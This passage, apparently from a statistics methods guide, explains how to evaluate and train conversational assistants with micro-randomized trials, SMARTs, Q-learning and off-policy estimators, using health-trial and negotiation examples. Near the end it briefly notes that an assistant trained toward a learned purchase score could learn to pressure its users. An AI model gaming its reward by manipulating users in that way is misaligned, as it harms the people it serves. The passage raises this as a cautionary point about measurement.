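In the running example, an opening question is worth 0.045 if a fair coin decides the reply to pushback, but 0.08 if the best reply follows each opening. The trial's probabilities can even determine the sign of an effect. If half of the users get each opening, evidence after pushback has a distal effect of

0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.20 = +0.035

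compared with "why?". If the trial instead opens with a correction for 80% of users, the effect is

0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.20 = −0.016

In the second trial, a developer who looked only at the two average effects would choose to open with a question and then ask why. That policy has a value of 0.46, while the best one has a value of 0.58. The developer could avoid this mistake by estimating the effect of evidence separately for each opening, because that effect is −0.10 after a correction and +0.20 after a question. But in a conversation of 20 turns, analysts can examine only a few such combinations, so they need some idea beforehand of which ones matter.

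Repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose each question an assistant asks adds 0.03 to the chance of success, but each pair of questions in consecutive turns lowers it by 0.02. At any turn except the first and last, the average effect of asking is 0.03 − 2 × 0.02 × p, where p is the probability of a question at each neighboring turn. This effect is +0.01 in a trial with p = 0.5 and −0.006 in one with p = 0.9. Yet asking at all 20 turns raises the chance of success by 20 × 0.03 − 19 × 0.02 = 0.22 compared with never asking.

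Lin and Qian (2026) warn in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* that the excursion effect indicates whether giving a treatment more or less often than the trial did would help, not how always giving it compares with never giving it. For the same reason, Boruvka and colleagues advise researchers to report each treatment's frequency alongside its estimated effect.

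### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive adults to move more. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports a six-week micro-randomized trial of the app with 44 adults. Five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion suited to the person's current situation. Half of the suggestions were for a short walk and the rest for brief movements such as stretching. The proximal outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, recorded by a wristband.

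Each person had 42 × 5 = 210 decision points. At each one, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6 if the person was eligible. People were ineligible, for example, while driving or walking. They were eligible at about 80% of decision points. The later analyses described here use data from 37 participants, or roughly 6,200 randomizations.

On average, a suggestion increased the step count by 14%, or 35 steps, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). Walking suggestions increased it by 24%, while suggestions to stretch or stand had no detectable effect.

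The effect changed greatly over time, so the average is an incomplete summary. Qian, Russell and colleagues let the effect vary by day and estimated a 66% increase on the first day, a 16% increase on day 21 and a 21% decrease on day 42. They fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the figure for the last day is less certain than the overall decline. People may have become used to the suggestions or tired of them. A user might also welcome an assistant's first clarifying question but resent the eighth, so analysts should check whether effects change over the conversation.

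Qian also estimated the effect of suggestions in the first five weeks on average daily steps in week six. The average effect of one suggestion was 69 steps a day (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). The estimate was 344 for the first decision point (−74 to 761) and fell by 3.4 with each later one (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian suggests that early prompts may help form a habit and that future apps should concentrate their support near the start.

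The evidence for this is weak because all three intervals include zero, and the estimates are too imprecise to be useful in planning. There were 175 decision points in the first five weeks, so if the effects simply added up, an average of 69 steps would mean that the suggestions raised daily activity by 0.6 × 175 × 69, or about 7,200 steps, which is hardly believable for a few phone prompts a day.

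### Trials that involve language models

Researchers have used repeated randomization with language models, but mainly to choose a message or activity, not the replies within a conversation. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), each participant received one motivational message a day for four weeks, from one of five systems chosen at random each day. Two systems sent fixed templates, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the messages for the other three.

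Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 took part actively and rated 941 messages from 1 to 5. The three language-model systems averaged 3.79 to 3.89, and the two template systems averaged 2.62 and 2.76. This is strong evidence that participants preferred the language-model messages on the day they received them, but weaker evidence that they did so because the messages were personal, since the template messages were also noticeably shorter.

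The trial provided little evidence about lasting motivation. The researchers could match start and end surveys for only 28 people, and the changes were small and mixed. Everyone had also received messages from a mix of systems, so simply comparing the two surveys couldn't show the effect of any one system. One of the systems read the participant's last ten days of messages before writing a new one. Most of those messages probably came from the other four systems. If so, the trial tested how well this system could fill in for a day, not how well it would work as a participant's regular system.

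*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to conversation. Over five weeks, 25 psychotherapy students practiced by talking with simulated patients. After each session, the system randomly assigned one of four review activities, in which students reflected on either the whole session or particular remarks, with or without AI feedback. Because students chose when to practice, the number of randomizations per student ranged from 1 to 14, with a median of seven. The number of turns varies between users of an assistant in the same way.

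On a seven-point scale, students rated feedback combined with reflection on particular remarks 1.29 points higher than reflection on the whole session without feedback (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). But they gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions. If the activity influenced whether they answered, randomization no longer guarantees a fair comparison. The activity that students found most useful also reduced the measured use of strong questions in the next session, so it did not clearly improve their skills.

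Fresh and Shin propose randomizing messages within the conversation. At a chosen turn, the researcher looks at the history and draws the next message from a distribution fixed by the design. This gives the effect of a message given its history, but only at the points where the researcher intervenes, so Fresh and Shin call it a local message effect.

They relate the design to a SMART, but they aim to measure a message's effect, not to find the best policy. For example, a researcher could randomly assign civil or uncivil messages and compare their effects in conversations that had so far been friendly, mixed or hostile. The average effect across these groups would depend on how common each group is in the study.

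The proposal does not include an experiment. Randomizing the message would remove confounding at the chosen turns, but the same message can still mean different things to a user depending on the conversation history, which makes the average effect harder to interpret.

### Randomizing kinds of reply in free text

Fresh and Shin also consider limiting the assistant to a fixed set of messages. This makes similar histories recur more often but makes the exchange less like a real conversation. A less restrictive method, used in the vaccine SMART, is to randomize an instruction and let the language model write the reply. At each eligible turn, the program randomly picks an instruction such as "end with one question" or "do not ask a question".

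Researchers should again check whether the replies followed the instruction, but not exclude those that did not. If a new instruction is drawn at every eligible turn, the program also has to remove each one after the assistant replies. Otherwise, the instruction from turn 3 might still apply at turn 4 and contradict the new one. The reply itself stays in the conversation because its influence on later turns is part of the effect.

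This design estimates the effect of the instruction, which can differ from the effect of asking a question because the assistant doesn't always follow the instruction. Suppose 90% of replies contain a question when the instruction calls for one and 30% do when it forbids one. If the first instruction raises engagement by 0.03 compared with the second, dividing by the difference of 0.6 gives an effect of 0.05 per question. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, and Fresh and Shin discuss it for features of whole conversations. It applies to replies in which the instruction determined whether the assistant asked a question, and it assumes that no reply would contain a question only when the instruction forbids one.

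It also assumes that the instruction affects users only through the question, which is often false. A model told to end with a question may also write less. If the shorter text accounts for 0.02 of the gain, the effect of a question is only 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017. Fresh and Shin call this problem feature bundling, and the shorter templates in the messaging trial are an example.

Researchers can reduce the problem by randomizing a suspected feature separately, for instance by randomly choosing one instruction about questions and another about length. They can then estimate each instruction's effect and whether the two interact. Lin and Qian provide methods for trials with more than two options and yes-or-no outcomes. One of their examples is MiWaves, a trial of an app for reducing cannabis use, in which participants randomly receive either no message or one of six types that differ in length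 and in the response they request. A developer who only wants to know whether to add an instruction to the system may not need to separate the features, because that decision depends on the instruction's overall effect.

### When to use this design instead of a SMART

A micro-randomized trial is the better choice when the same decision recurs many times and its effect appears soon afterwards. Such decisions include whether to ask a clarifying question, give an example or check the user's understanding. The developer can use the trial to learn which reply helps at which point, and then write a better policy.

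A SMART is better when there are only a few important decisions, the outcome comes at the end, and the value of one reply depends heavily on what follows. The vaccine example fits because its best opening and best second reply have to be chosen together. Researchers can also combine the designs by assigning one component to each user for the whole study and randomizing another repeatedly. The 2022 version of *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, by Qian, Walton and colleagues, describes such a trial of BariFit, a program that helps people maintain their weight after bariatric surgery.

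A policy built from excursion effects still needs its own test. If a trial finds that asking a question helps at turns 3, 8 and 15, the developer knows the average effect of each question when the other turns remain random, but not the effect of asking all three. An ordinary trial would measure that by randomly assigning new users to the current assistant or to one that asks all three questions.

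## How does Q-learning find the best reply at each turn, and when does it mislead?

Data from a SMART can also support more specific rules than its embedded policies. For example, the best answer to pushback might depend on how long the user's message was or whether it mentioned a doctor. Statisticians often search for such rules with Q-learning, a series of regressions that starts with the last decision and works backward.

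### Working backward from the last reply

The value of an opening depends on what the assistant does next, so the analyst has to settle the last reply first. For two decision points, the equations are

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂]

V₂(h₂) = max over a₂ of Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[V₂(H₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁]

Q₂ is the expected outcome after each possible second reply, and V₂ is the expected outcome after the best one. Q₁ is the expected outcome after each opening if the assistant then gives the best second reply. Solving the last decision first is called backward induction. With more than two decisions, the analyst repeats the last two equations for each earlier decision.

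Q-learning estimates Q₂ and Q₁ by regression. With the 2,000 users of the vaccine SMART, it works as follows:

1. Fit a regression to the users who pushed back. After a question, it predicts a success rate of 0.5 for evidence and 0.3 for "why?". After a correction, it predicts 0.2 for evidence and 0.3 for "why?".
2. Replace the outcome of each of these users with the best prediction for that user, which is 0.5 after a question and 0.3 after a correction. Users who engaged had no second decision, so they keep their own outcomes.
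3. Compare the averages of these new outcomes for the two openings.

| Opening | Successes among users who engaged | Predicted successes among users who pushed back | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 350 of 500 | 500 × 0.3 = 150 | 500 / 1,000 = 0.50 |
| Ask | 280 of 400 | 600 × 0.5 = 300 | 580 / 1,000 = 0.58 |

The best policy is again to ask and then present evidence. The analysis also gives the best second reply after a correction, which is useful if the assistant has already chosen that worse opening. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) points out that "optimal" always means the best among a specified set of options.

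With more features, the regression needs a formula. Wang and Tom split the Q-function into two parts:

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = m(h₂) + a₂C(h₂)

Here a₂ is 1 for one reply and 0 for the other. The treatment-free term m is the expected outcome when a₂ = 0, and the contrast C is the gain from choosing a₂ = 1. If a₁ is 1 for an opening question and a₂ is 1 for evidence, the vaccine example becomes

Q₂ = 0.3 + a₂(−0.1 + 0.3a₁)

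The assistant should present evidence whenever the contrast is positive. An analyst can add other features of the history to the contrast to see whether the best reply depends on them.

Regressing the outcome on both replies and the user's reaction in a single model, though simpler, can bias the estimated effect of the opening reply because it adjusts for a reaction that the opening caused. Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues demonstrated this bias in *Q-Learning* (2012) with 1,000 simulated trials of 500 people each. Neither treatment affected the outcome, but the first affected an intermediate measure, and an unrecorded trait influenced both that measure and the outcome. The single regression gave the first treatment an average effect of −0.10, while Q-learning gave the correct answer of zero.

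Q-learning's last regression contains the same error, but the next step cancels it. In the last regression, the coefficient is −0.1 for the first treatment and 0.2 for the intermediate measure, which the first treatment raises by 0.5. The next step regresses the predicted outcomes on the first treatment alone, so the first treatment's coefficient becomes −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.

Computer scientists also use the name Q-learning for an online algorithm, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It updates its estimates after every step:

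Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α[max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)]

This version applies when rewards come only at the end. The new history is h′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the update. Suppose the current estimate for asking is 0.52, the user pushes back, and the best estimate at that point is 0.50. With α = 0.1, the estimate for asking falls to 0.518. The online algorithm must also choose which replies to try while it learns, whereas the statisticians' version analyzes a finished dataset. *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty, 2022) surveys both traditions and attributes the limited use of these methods in health care partly to poor links between methodologists and applied researchers.

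### A trial of treatments for ADHD

In *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD*, Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues (2016) used a SMART to study which treatment for attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder should come first. They recruited 152 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 146 completed the study. At the start of a school year, they randomly assigned each child to a low dose of medication or a low-intensity behavioral treatment. The behavioral treatment consisted of eight group training sessions for parents and a daily report card from school, with rewards at home.

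After eight weeks, and then monthly, the researchers checked whether each child needed more help. If so, they randomized the child again, either to more of the same treatment or to adding the other one. The main outcome was how often the child broke classroom rules, which observers counted at the end of the year.

Children who started with behavioral treatment broke 8.4 rules an hour, compared with 12.6 for those who started with medication. Yet the early results had favored medication, since 47% of the children who started with it needed more help at school during the year, compared with 67% of those who started with behavioral treatment. As with engagement in the vaccine example, choosing the first step by its early response rate would have meant picking the worse one.

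The results for the four embedded policies were as follows:

| First treatment | If the child needs more help | Rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events outside class per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | More behavioral treatment | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioral | Add medication | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication | More medication | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication | Add behavioral treatment | 14.3 | 5.5 |

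The best second step after behavioral treatment depends on which outcome is measured. More behavioral treatment led to fewer rule violations (p = 0.054), but adding medication led to fewer disciplinary events, such as being sent to the principal's office. Pelham and colleagues considered it best overall to start with behavioral treatment and then add medication, because this policy did well on most of the other measures.

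The two policies that combined both treatments had very different results depending on which came first. Parents' attendance may explain this. Among families who started with behavioral treatment, 69% attended an adequate number of training sessions. Among those who started with medication and were later assigned to behavioral treatment, only 11% did, and 60% attended none. The groups are not equivalent, because the second includes only families whose children still needed help, but the gap is large. An assistant's opening reply could similarly affect whether users are willing to follow its later suggestions.

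Nahum-Shani and colleagues used Q-learning on this trial's data to look for a more finely tailored policy. The outcome was a teacher's rating of each child's classroom performance, from 1 to 5. They had usable data for 138 children, 81 of whom had been randomized a second time.

The first regression covered these 81 children and tested whether the best second step depended on the first treatment or on how well the family had adhered to it. If adherence had been low, adding the other treatment did better than increasing the first one, by about 1.5 points after medication and 1.3 points after behavioral treatment. If adherence had been high, increasing the first treatment was estimated to do better, but the confidence intervals included zero. The article's methods and results sections code the two options in opposite ways, so the directions of the effects reported here follow its written conclusions.

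The analysis then compared the first treatments, assuming the best second step would follow. Among children who had not taken medication the previous year, starting with behavioral treatment did better by 0.34 points (90% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.68). For children who had, the result was inconclusive. The resulting policy starts with behavioral treatment for children who have not recently taken medication and allows either treatment first for those who have. If a child then needs more help and adherence has been low, the policy adds the other treatment.

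The Q-learning policy is more detailed than the four embedded policies, none of which uses adherence or earlier medication. But it is based on small groups, with an average of about 20 children for each combination of adherence level and second step. The researchers also set the cut-offs for low adherence after looking at how adherence was distributed, and they left out children with missing data. They present the analysis as an illustration, and the policy would need a new trial before anyone relied on it.

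### The estimated best value is too high

Q-learning takes the maximum of several estimates, and the largest estimate is often the one with the luckiest error. Suppose that evidence and "why?" both have a true success rate of 0.3 after pushback, and that 250 users receive each. Each estimate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 250) = 0.029. The expected value of the larger one is

0.3 + 0.029/√π ≈ 0.316

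so the estimated value of choosing the best reply is about 0.016 too high on average.

Adding irrelevant features makes this worse. If an analyst splits the same 500 users into ten groups by a feature that makes no difference, each group has 25 users per reply and the bias rises to about 0.05. The tailored policy will then appear to have a success rate of about 0.35, although every policy in this example has a true rate of 0.30.

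The bias carries over to earlier decisions. If half of the users push back after a correction, overestimating the value of the best next reply by 0.016 adds 0.008 to the estimated value of correcting. An opening followed by a clear best reply is barely overestimated in this way. Q-learning therefore slightly favors openings that lead to choices between similarly good replies, especially if few users have reached those choices.

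### Confidence intervals near ties

Near-ties between replies also cause problems for confidence intervals. The estimates in the last regression follow a normal distribution, but the outcome for the regression before it includes the maximum of the replies' estimated values. Small errors don't affect which reply has the maximum when one is clearly better, but they can when two are nearly tied, and the first-stage estimate then no longer follows a normal distribution.

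The bootstrap, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, doesn't solve this. It draws many new samples of n users from the original n, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. Suppose two replies are equally good but the data show a gap of 0.04 by chance. The estimates from the new samples will vary around 0.04 instead of zero, as they would if one reply really were better. A larger trial doesn't help, because the chance gap and the variation between samples shrink at the same rate.

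Statisticians have developed several remedies:

- **Soft-thresholding** shrinks the estimated gap between replies and sets it to zero if it is small compared with its standard error. Nahum-Shani and colleagues used this method and report that it gave accurate intervals in a wide range of simulations. But it can also shrink small gaps that are real.
- **The m-out-of-n bootstrap** draws samples of m users, with m smaller than n, and rescales the results. In the example, the gap of 0.04 is about one standard error with 250 users per reply but less than half of one with 50, so the smaller samples imitate a tie more closely. The analyst has to choose m. If it is too large, the original problem returns, and if it is too small, the intervals become unreliable or too wide.
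- **Adaptive intervals** use ordinary methods where one reply is clearly better. Where it isn't, they consider a range of possible true gaps and report an interval wide enough to cover all of them. They take more computation and can be much wider than necessary near ties.
- **Held-out evaluation** uses some users to choose the policy and others to estimate its value. The errors in the second group had no influence on the choice, so the upward bias disappears. With 1,000 of the 2,000 users held out, the standard error for "ask, then evidence" rises from 0.020 to 0.028, and the analyst has only half the users to find the policy in the first place.

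Held-out evaluation is usually the most useful for a developer choosing an assistant because it estimates the value of the policy that the developer would deploy. The other three help answer questions about the first decision, such as whether an opening question is better than a correction. A near tie between two replies matters little for the choice itself, since the slightly worse reply is almost as good as the better one.

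### When the regression is wrong

A larger trial reduces these errors, but it doesn't correct a regression that leaves out something important. Suppose the vaccine SMART opens with a correction for 80% of its 2,000 users, and the analyst assumes that evidence has the same effect after either opening. Of the users who push back, 800 do so after a correction and 240 after a question. The estimated effect of evidence is then

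(800 × (−0.10) + 240 × 0.20) / 1,040 = −0.031

The regression therefore recommends asking why in both cases. The next step favors opening with a question and predicts a value of 0.53 for the whole policy. The policy's true value is 0.46, while the best policy's is 0.58. Testing the policy on held-out users would show that the prediction was wrong, but not which policy to use instead.

A-learning, or advantage learning, requires fewer assumptions. As Schulte and colleagues explain, it needs a model of the contrast between treatments and a model of how people came to receive each treatment, but no correct model of the rest of the outcome. In a SMART, the program sets the probabilities, so the second model is known. Let p(H₂) be the probability that A₂ = 1. A simple version of A-learning chooses C so that

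(A₂ − p(H₂)) × (Y − A₂C(H₂))

averages zero, both by itself and when multiplied by each feature in the contrast. This is the same centering that protects the analysis of micro-randomized trials.

Holding firm had no real effect in the earlier example with mildly annoyed and angry users, but a regression that left out mood would give an effect of 0.36. A-learning with the correct probabilities gives zero, even though it does not model how mood affects the outcome.

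For the decision before, A-learning starts with each person's actual outcome and adds the estimated loss from not receiving the best treatment:

Ṽ₂ = Y + max(C(H₂), 0) − A₂C(H₂)

In the original vaccine SMART, this adds 0.2 for each user who received "why?" after an opening question. The average for users who pushed back after a question is then (150 + 90 + 300 × 0.2) / 600 = 0.5, as before.

A-learning would not have prevented the error of assuming that evidence has the same effect after either opening, because that assumption concerns the contrast, which A-learning also models. Like Q-learning, it takes a maximum, so it has the same problems near ties. When all of Q-learning's regressions are correct, A-learning generally gives noisier estimates. It is most attractive when the probabilities are known and the outcome is hard to model, as in most randomized trials of assistants. If the probabilities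 are estimated, combining them with an outcome model can make the analysis doubly robust, which means it remains valid if either model is correct.

Even a correct regression can use only the information the analyst gives it. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) note in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that doctors can outperform the best policy from a perfect trial if they notice things the trial didn't record. A language model that reads the user's whole message may likewise outperform a rule based only on the label "pushback".

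Suppose that half of the users who push back after a question have a factual objection and half are upset. Evidence works for 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, while asking "why?" works for 10% and 50%. Across both groups, the success rates are 50% for evidence and 30% for "why?", as in the running example, so Q-learning based on the label alone would always recommend evidence. An assistant that could tell the two kinds of user apart would succeed with 65% of them instead of 50%.

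Laurendeau and colleagues propose policies that follow the doctor until switching to a learned rule does better. Learning these policies requires a record of what the doctor would have done, and doctors have little reason to report this carefully when an algorithm's choice will replace theirs. The same record should be easier to get for an assistant, because the evaluator can run the model without any added instruction and log what kind of reply it gives.

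### Teaching a language model with a Q-function

In all these examples, the analyst chooses from a short list of kinds of reply. A language model chooses from all possible texts, so finding the reply with the highest estimated value is much harder. Researchers have instead used final outcomes to make the model's better replies more likely.

The simplest method gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* to teach a model when to ask clarifying questions. They simulated conversations, scored each as a whole, and trained the model to imitate all its replies, weighting each reply by its conversation's score. They report that this worked better than imitating only the best conversations or learning from pairs of better and worse replies.

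Although this gives undeserved credit in any one conversation, the errors average out over many. Under ideal conditions, the new probability of each reply is proportional to its old probability times its Q-value under the old policy. This improves the policy, but slowly. If the assistant in the vaccine example starts by choosing each reply with equal probability, the probability of an opening question rises from 50% to 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.475) = 52%. After a question and pushback, the probability of evidence rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%.

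Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, fit a Q-function explicitly. Their method, IterPO, repeats three steps:

1. Deploy the current assistant and record its conversations and their outcomes.
2. Train a second model to predict the final outcome from the history and the assistant's next reply. This model is an estimate of Q^π, the Q-function of the current policy π.
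3. Generate several replies to each recorded history, score them with the Q-function, and train the assistant to give high-scoring replies more often. For this, they use GRPO, a common training method that compares replies to the same prompt.

The third step is ordinary single-turn training because the Q-function already accounts for the rest of the conversation. The method therefore needs no user simulator during training.

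Unlike the statisticians' Q-learning, IterPO does not assume that the best replies will follow. Jiang and colleagues chose Q^π because repeatedly maximizing over possible replies would soon lead to texts unlike anything in the data. Their main theorem explains why improving single replies is enough. Let π′ be the new policy. If

E[Q^π(h, A)] with A drawn from π′ ≥ E[Q^π(h, A)] with A drawn from π

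at every history h, then V(π′) ≥ V(π). The proof rests on a formula which, without discounting, is

V(π′) − V(π) = E[Σ_t Adv^π(H_t, A_t)] over conversations with π′

The total improvement is the sum of the new replies' expected advantages under the old policy, so it can't be negative if none of those advantages are. In the vaccine example, let π be "correct, then ask why", which also asks why if a conversation opens with a question. Let π′ be "ask, then evidence". The opening question has an advantage of 0.46 − 0.50 = −0.04. Evidence has an advantage of 0.20 and is needed in 60% of conversations, so it adds 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The total is −0.04 + 0.12 = 0.08, which is the difference between the policies' values.

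The best policy in this case doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because its opening question scores lower than the correction under the old policy. Even with a perfect Q-function, IterPO would need two rounds to reach it. In the first round, it would learn to present evidence after a question and pushback. In the second, an opening question would score 0.58 and replace the correction. If the original assistant never opened with a question, IterPO couldn't learn either step from the recorded conversations.

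The theorem also assumes that the Q-function is correct. If its scores can be wrong by up to ε and the training falls short of the best possible result by up to δ, the guarantee in the form used for the experiments becomes

V(π′) − V(π) ≥ −(δ + 2ε) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each turn of delay. With γ = 0.9, perfect training and scores that are wrong by up to 0.05, the right side is −1. For an outcome between 0 and 1, that guarantees nothing, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

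Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six negotiation games, with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on both sides. One copy learned over four rounds of 400 conversations each, and the other stayed the same. These are the average discounted rewards on 100 new scenarios per game:

| Game | Before training | Single-turn training | Best of five other methods | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
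| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing on a project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The single-turn version used the same procedure but counted only the current turn's reward, so comparing it with IterPO is the best test of whether the later conversation matters. IterPO's lead was at least 0.07 in three games, 0.05 in another and negligible in the other two. Looking ahead therefore helped in some games but not all. Discounting gives faster agreements a higher reward, but undiscounted rewards also rose in all six games.

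The comparison between methods is reasonably fair. The researchers chose each method's best round using the training scenarios, then reported that round's results on new scenarios, which avoids the bias of choosing and reporting the highest score on the same data. But they ran each method only three times, and the partner was always a language model that never changed. Real people might respond differently, and some would learn to resist the assistant's tactics.

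### Can a learned score replace a test?

A Q-function can score a reply before the conversation ends, but its scores can mislead when used to compare assistants, because Q^π predicts what happens if the old assistant writes every reply after that one. In the vaccine example, a Q-function from an assistant that always asks why would give an opening question 0.46, although the question's value is 0.58 if an assistant that presents evidence continues the conversation.

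The scores are also least reliable for unfamiliar replies. Jiang and colleagues warn that if an assistant nearly always gives the same reply, the Q-function is accurate for only a few replies. They suggest randomly varying the assistant's tone or length during data collection, which would require a correction for the difference between the two policies. Training toward high scores makes the unreliability worse because it also favors replies the Q-function overrates. If eight replies are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.07 too high on average.

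A Q-function can predict outcomes accurately on new conversations without distinguishing good replies from bad ones. In the example of the mild and angry users, a Q-function that gave every mild user a score of 0.7 and every angry user 0.1 would predict success rates perfectly. But its scores wouldn't help choose a reply, because they would depend only on the user.

A better check is to have a program choose at random, with equal probability, between the assistant's usual reply and the highest-scoring of several candidates at a chosen turn, then let the same assistant continue. If the Q-function predicts an average gain of 0.05, the evaluator can see whether outcomes improve by that much. If the success rate is near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting such a gain would require about 3,100 users, each randomized once.

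Even a Q-function that passes this check estimates only the outcome it was trained on. In the selling game, the reward is the sale price divided by the asking price, so a high score means a good deal for the seller, not the buyer. An assistant rewarded for purchases could likewise learn to raise its scores by pressuring its users.

A learned score is therefore more useful for finding possible improvements than for confirming them. Developers can use it to train an assistant or to choose a few promising versions for testing. To evaluate each new version, Jiang and colleagues recommend deploying it in an A/B test and measuring the outcomes directly.

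## Can one assistant be evaluated from another's logs?

Before letting users try a new assistant, a developer may want to estimate its value from the current assistant's conversations, which is called off-policy evaluation. The current assistant follows the logging policy, μ, and the new one follows the target policy, π. If the current assistant sometimes replied as the new one would, the developer can give those conversations more weight and leave out the ones the new assistant could not have had. The weights work as they do in a SMART, but nobody chose the current assistant's reply probabilities for this comparison, so the logs may contain few of the conversations the new assistant would be likely to have.

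### Weighting whole conversations

The probability of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's replies and the user's messages. A new assistant changes only the probabilities of the replies. Dividing the conversation's probability under π by its probability under μ therefore cancels everything about the user and leaves the importance weight:

W = Π_t ρ_t, with ρ_t = π(A_t | H_t) / μ(A_t | H_t)

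With c for a complete conversation and Y(c) for the average outcome after it,

V(π) = Σ_c P_π(c) Y(c) = Σ_c P_μ(c) W(c) Y(c) = E_μ[W Y]

The trajectory estimator replaces the last expectation with an average over the n logs:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i W_i Y_i

This estimator is unbiased and needs no model of how users behave. It requires consistency, overlap and sequential ignorability. Sequential ignorability holds if the log contains everything the assistant saw. The developer also has to know the probability of each logged reply under both policies.

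Suppose the developer has 2,000 logs of the vaccine conversation. The logging assistant corrects first 80% of the time and, after pushback, asks why 75% of the time. For the target policy "ask, then evidence", a log has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 if the assistant asked for reasons and the user engaged. The weight is 1/(0.2 × 0.25) = 20 if the user pushed back and the assistant presented evidence. All other logs have a weight of zero. If the results match the probabilities exactly, the first group has 160 logs with 112 successes and the second has 60 logs with 30 successes, so

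V̂ = (5 × 112 + 20 × 30) / 2,000 = 0.58

which is correct. The self-normalized form, used earlier for the SMART, divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. Here the weights add up to 2,000, so the result is the same, but in real data their sum varies by chance. If 70 logs instead of 60 fell into the second group, with half of them successes, the first formula would give 0.63 and the self-normalized one 0.57. The standard error is 0.059 for the first and 0.042 for the second. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that self-normalizing adds a bias that disappears as the number of logs grows, in return for less variance.

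The effective sample size is

ESS = (Σ_i W_i)² / Σ_i W_i²

For "ask, then evidence" this is 2,000² / (160 × 25 + 60 × 400) = 143. These are the self-normalized results for all four policies:

| Target policy | Logs with weight above zero | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then evidence | 1,000 | 5 | 640 | 0.45 | 0.019 |
| Correct, then ask why | 1,400 | 1.67 | 1,371 | 0.50 | 0.014 |
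| Ask, then evidence | 220 | 20 | 143 | 0.58 | 0.042 |
| Ask, then ask why | 340 | 6.67 | 333 | 0.46 | 0.027 |

The estimate is most precise for "correct, then ask why", which is what the logging assistant usually did. The logs cover the best policy, "ask, then evidence", least. Its lead of 0.08 over "correct, then ask why" has a standard error of 0.044, so the 95% confidence interval (−0.006 to 0.166) just includes zero. In the SMART with the same number of users, the standard error was 0.028. The developer would need about 8,900 logs to estimate the value of "ask, then evidence" as precisely as that SMART did.

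The estimate can still help evaluators decide what to test next. Jiang and Li describe a cautious rule of picking the policy with the highest lower confidence bound, and keeping the current policy if no bound exceeds its value. The lower bound for "ask, then evidence" is 0.498, slightly above the logging assistant's own average of 0.488, so following this rule would mean choosing "ask, then evidence".

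### Weighting each result by the replies before it

Some outcomes are sums of scores measured during the conversation, such as the number of messages in which the user engages. A reply can't affect a score measured before it. The per-decision estimator therefore weights each score only by the replies that came earlier:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t W_{i,1:t} Y_{i,t+1}

Here W_{i,1:t} is the product of the first t ratios and Y_{i,t+1} is the score after reply t. For example, this estimator can use all 400 logs that open with a question to estimate how many users engage with an opening question. Weighting whole conversations by "ask, then evidence" gives an effective sample size of only 143. The estimator offers no advantage for a belief measured a week later, because every reply comes before the measurement.

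Per-decision weighting can also make an estimate noisier. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives two-step examples in which it raised the variance, in one case from 0.12 to 0.24. This can happen because errors at different steps may cancel when they share a weight. Suppose every gain of one point after the first reply is followed by a loss of one point after the second. Every conversation then totals zero, so weighting whole conversations always gives exactly zero. Per-decision weighting gives the two scores different weights, so they no longer cancel.

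### Adding predictions of the outcome

A developer could also fit a Q-function to the logs and use it to predict the target policy's value directly. Such predictions vary less than weighted averages, but they are biased if the regression is wrong, and the logs may not reveal by how much. The doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weighted logs to correct it. For a single decision, each log contributes

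V̂(H) + ρ [Y − Q̂(H, A)]

where V̂(H) is the average of Q̂ over the replies that π might give. For longer conversations, Jiang and Li apply the same correction from the last decision back to the first:

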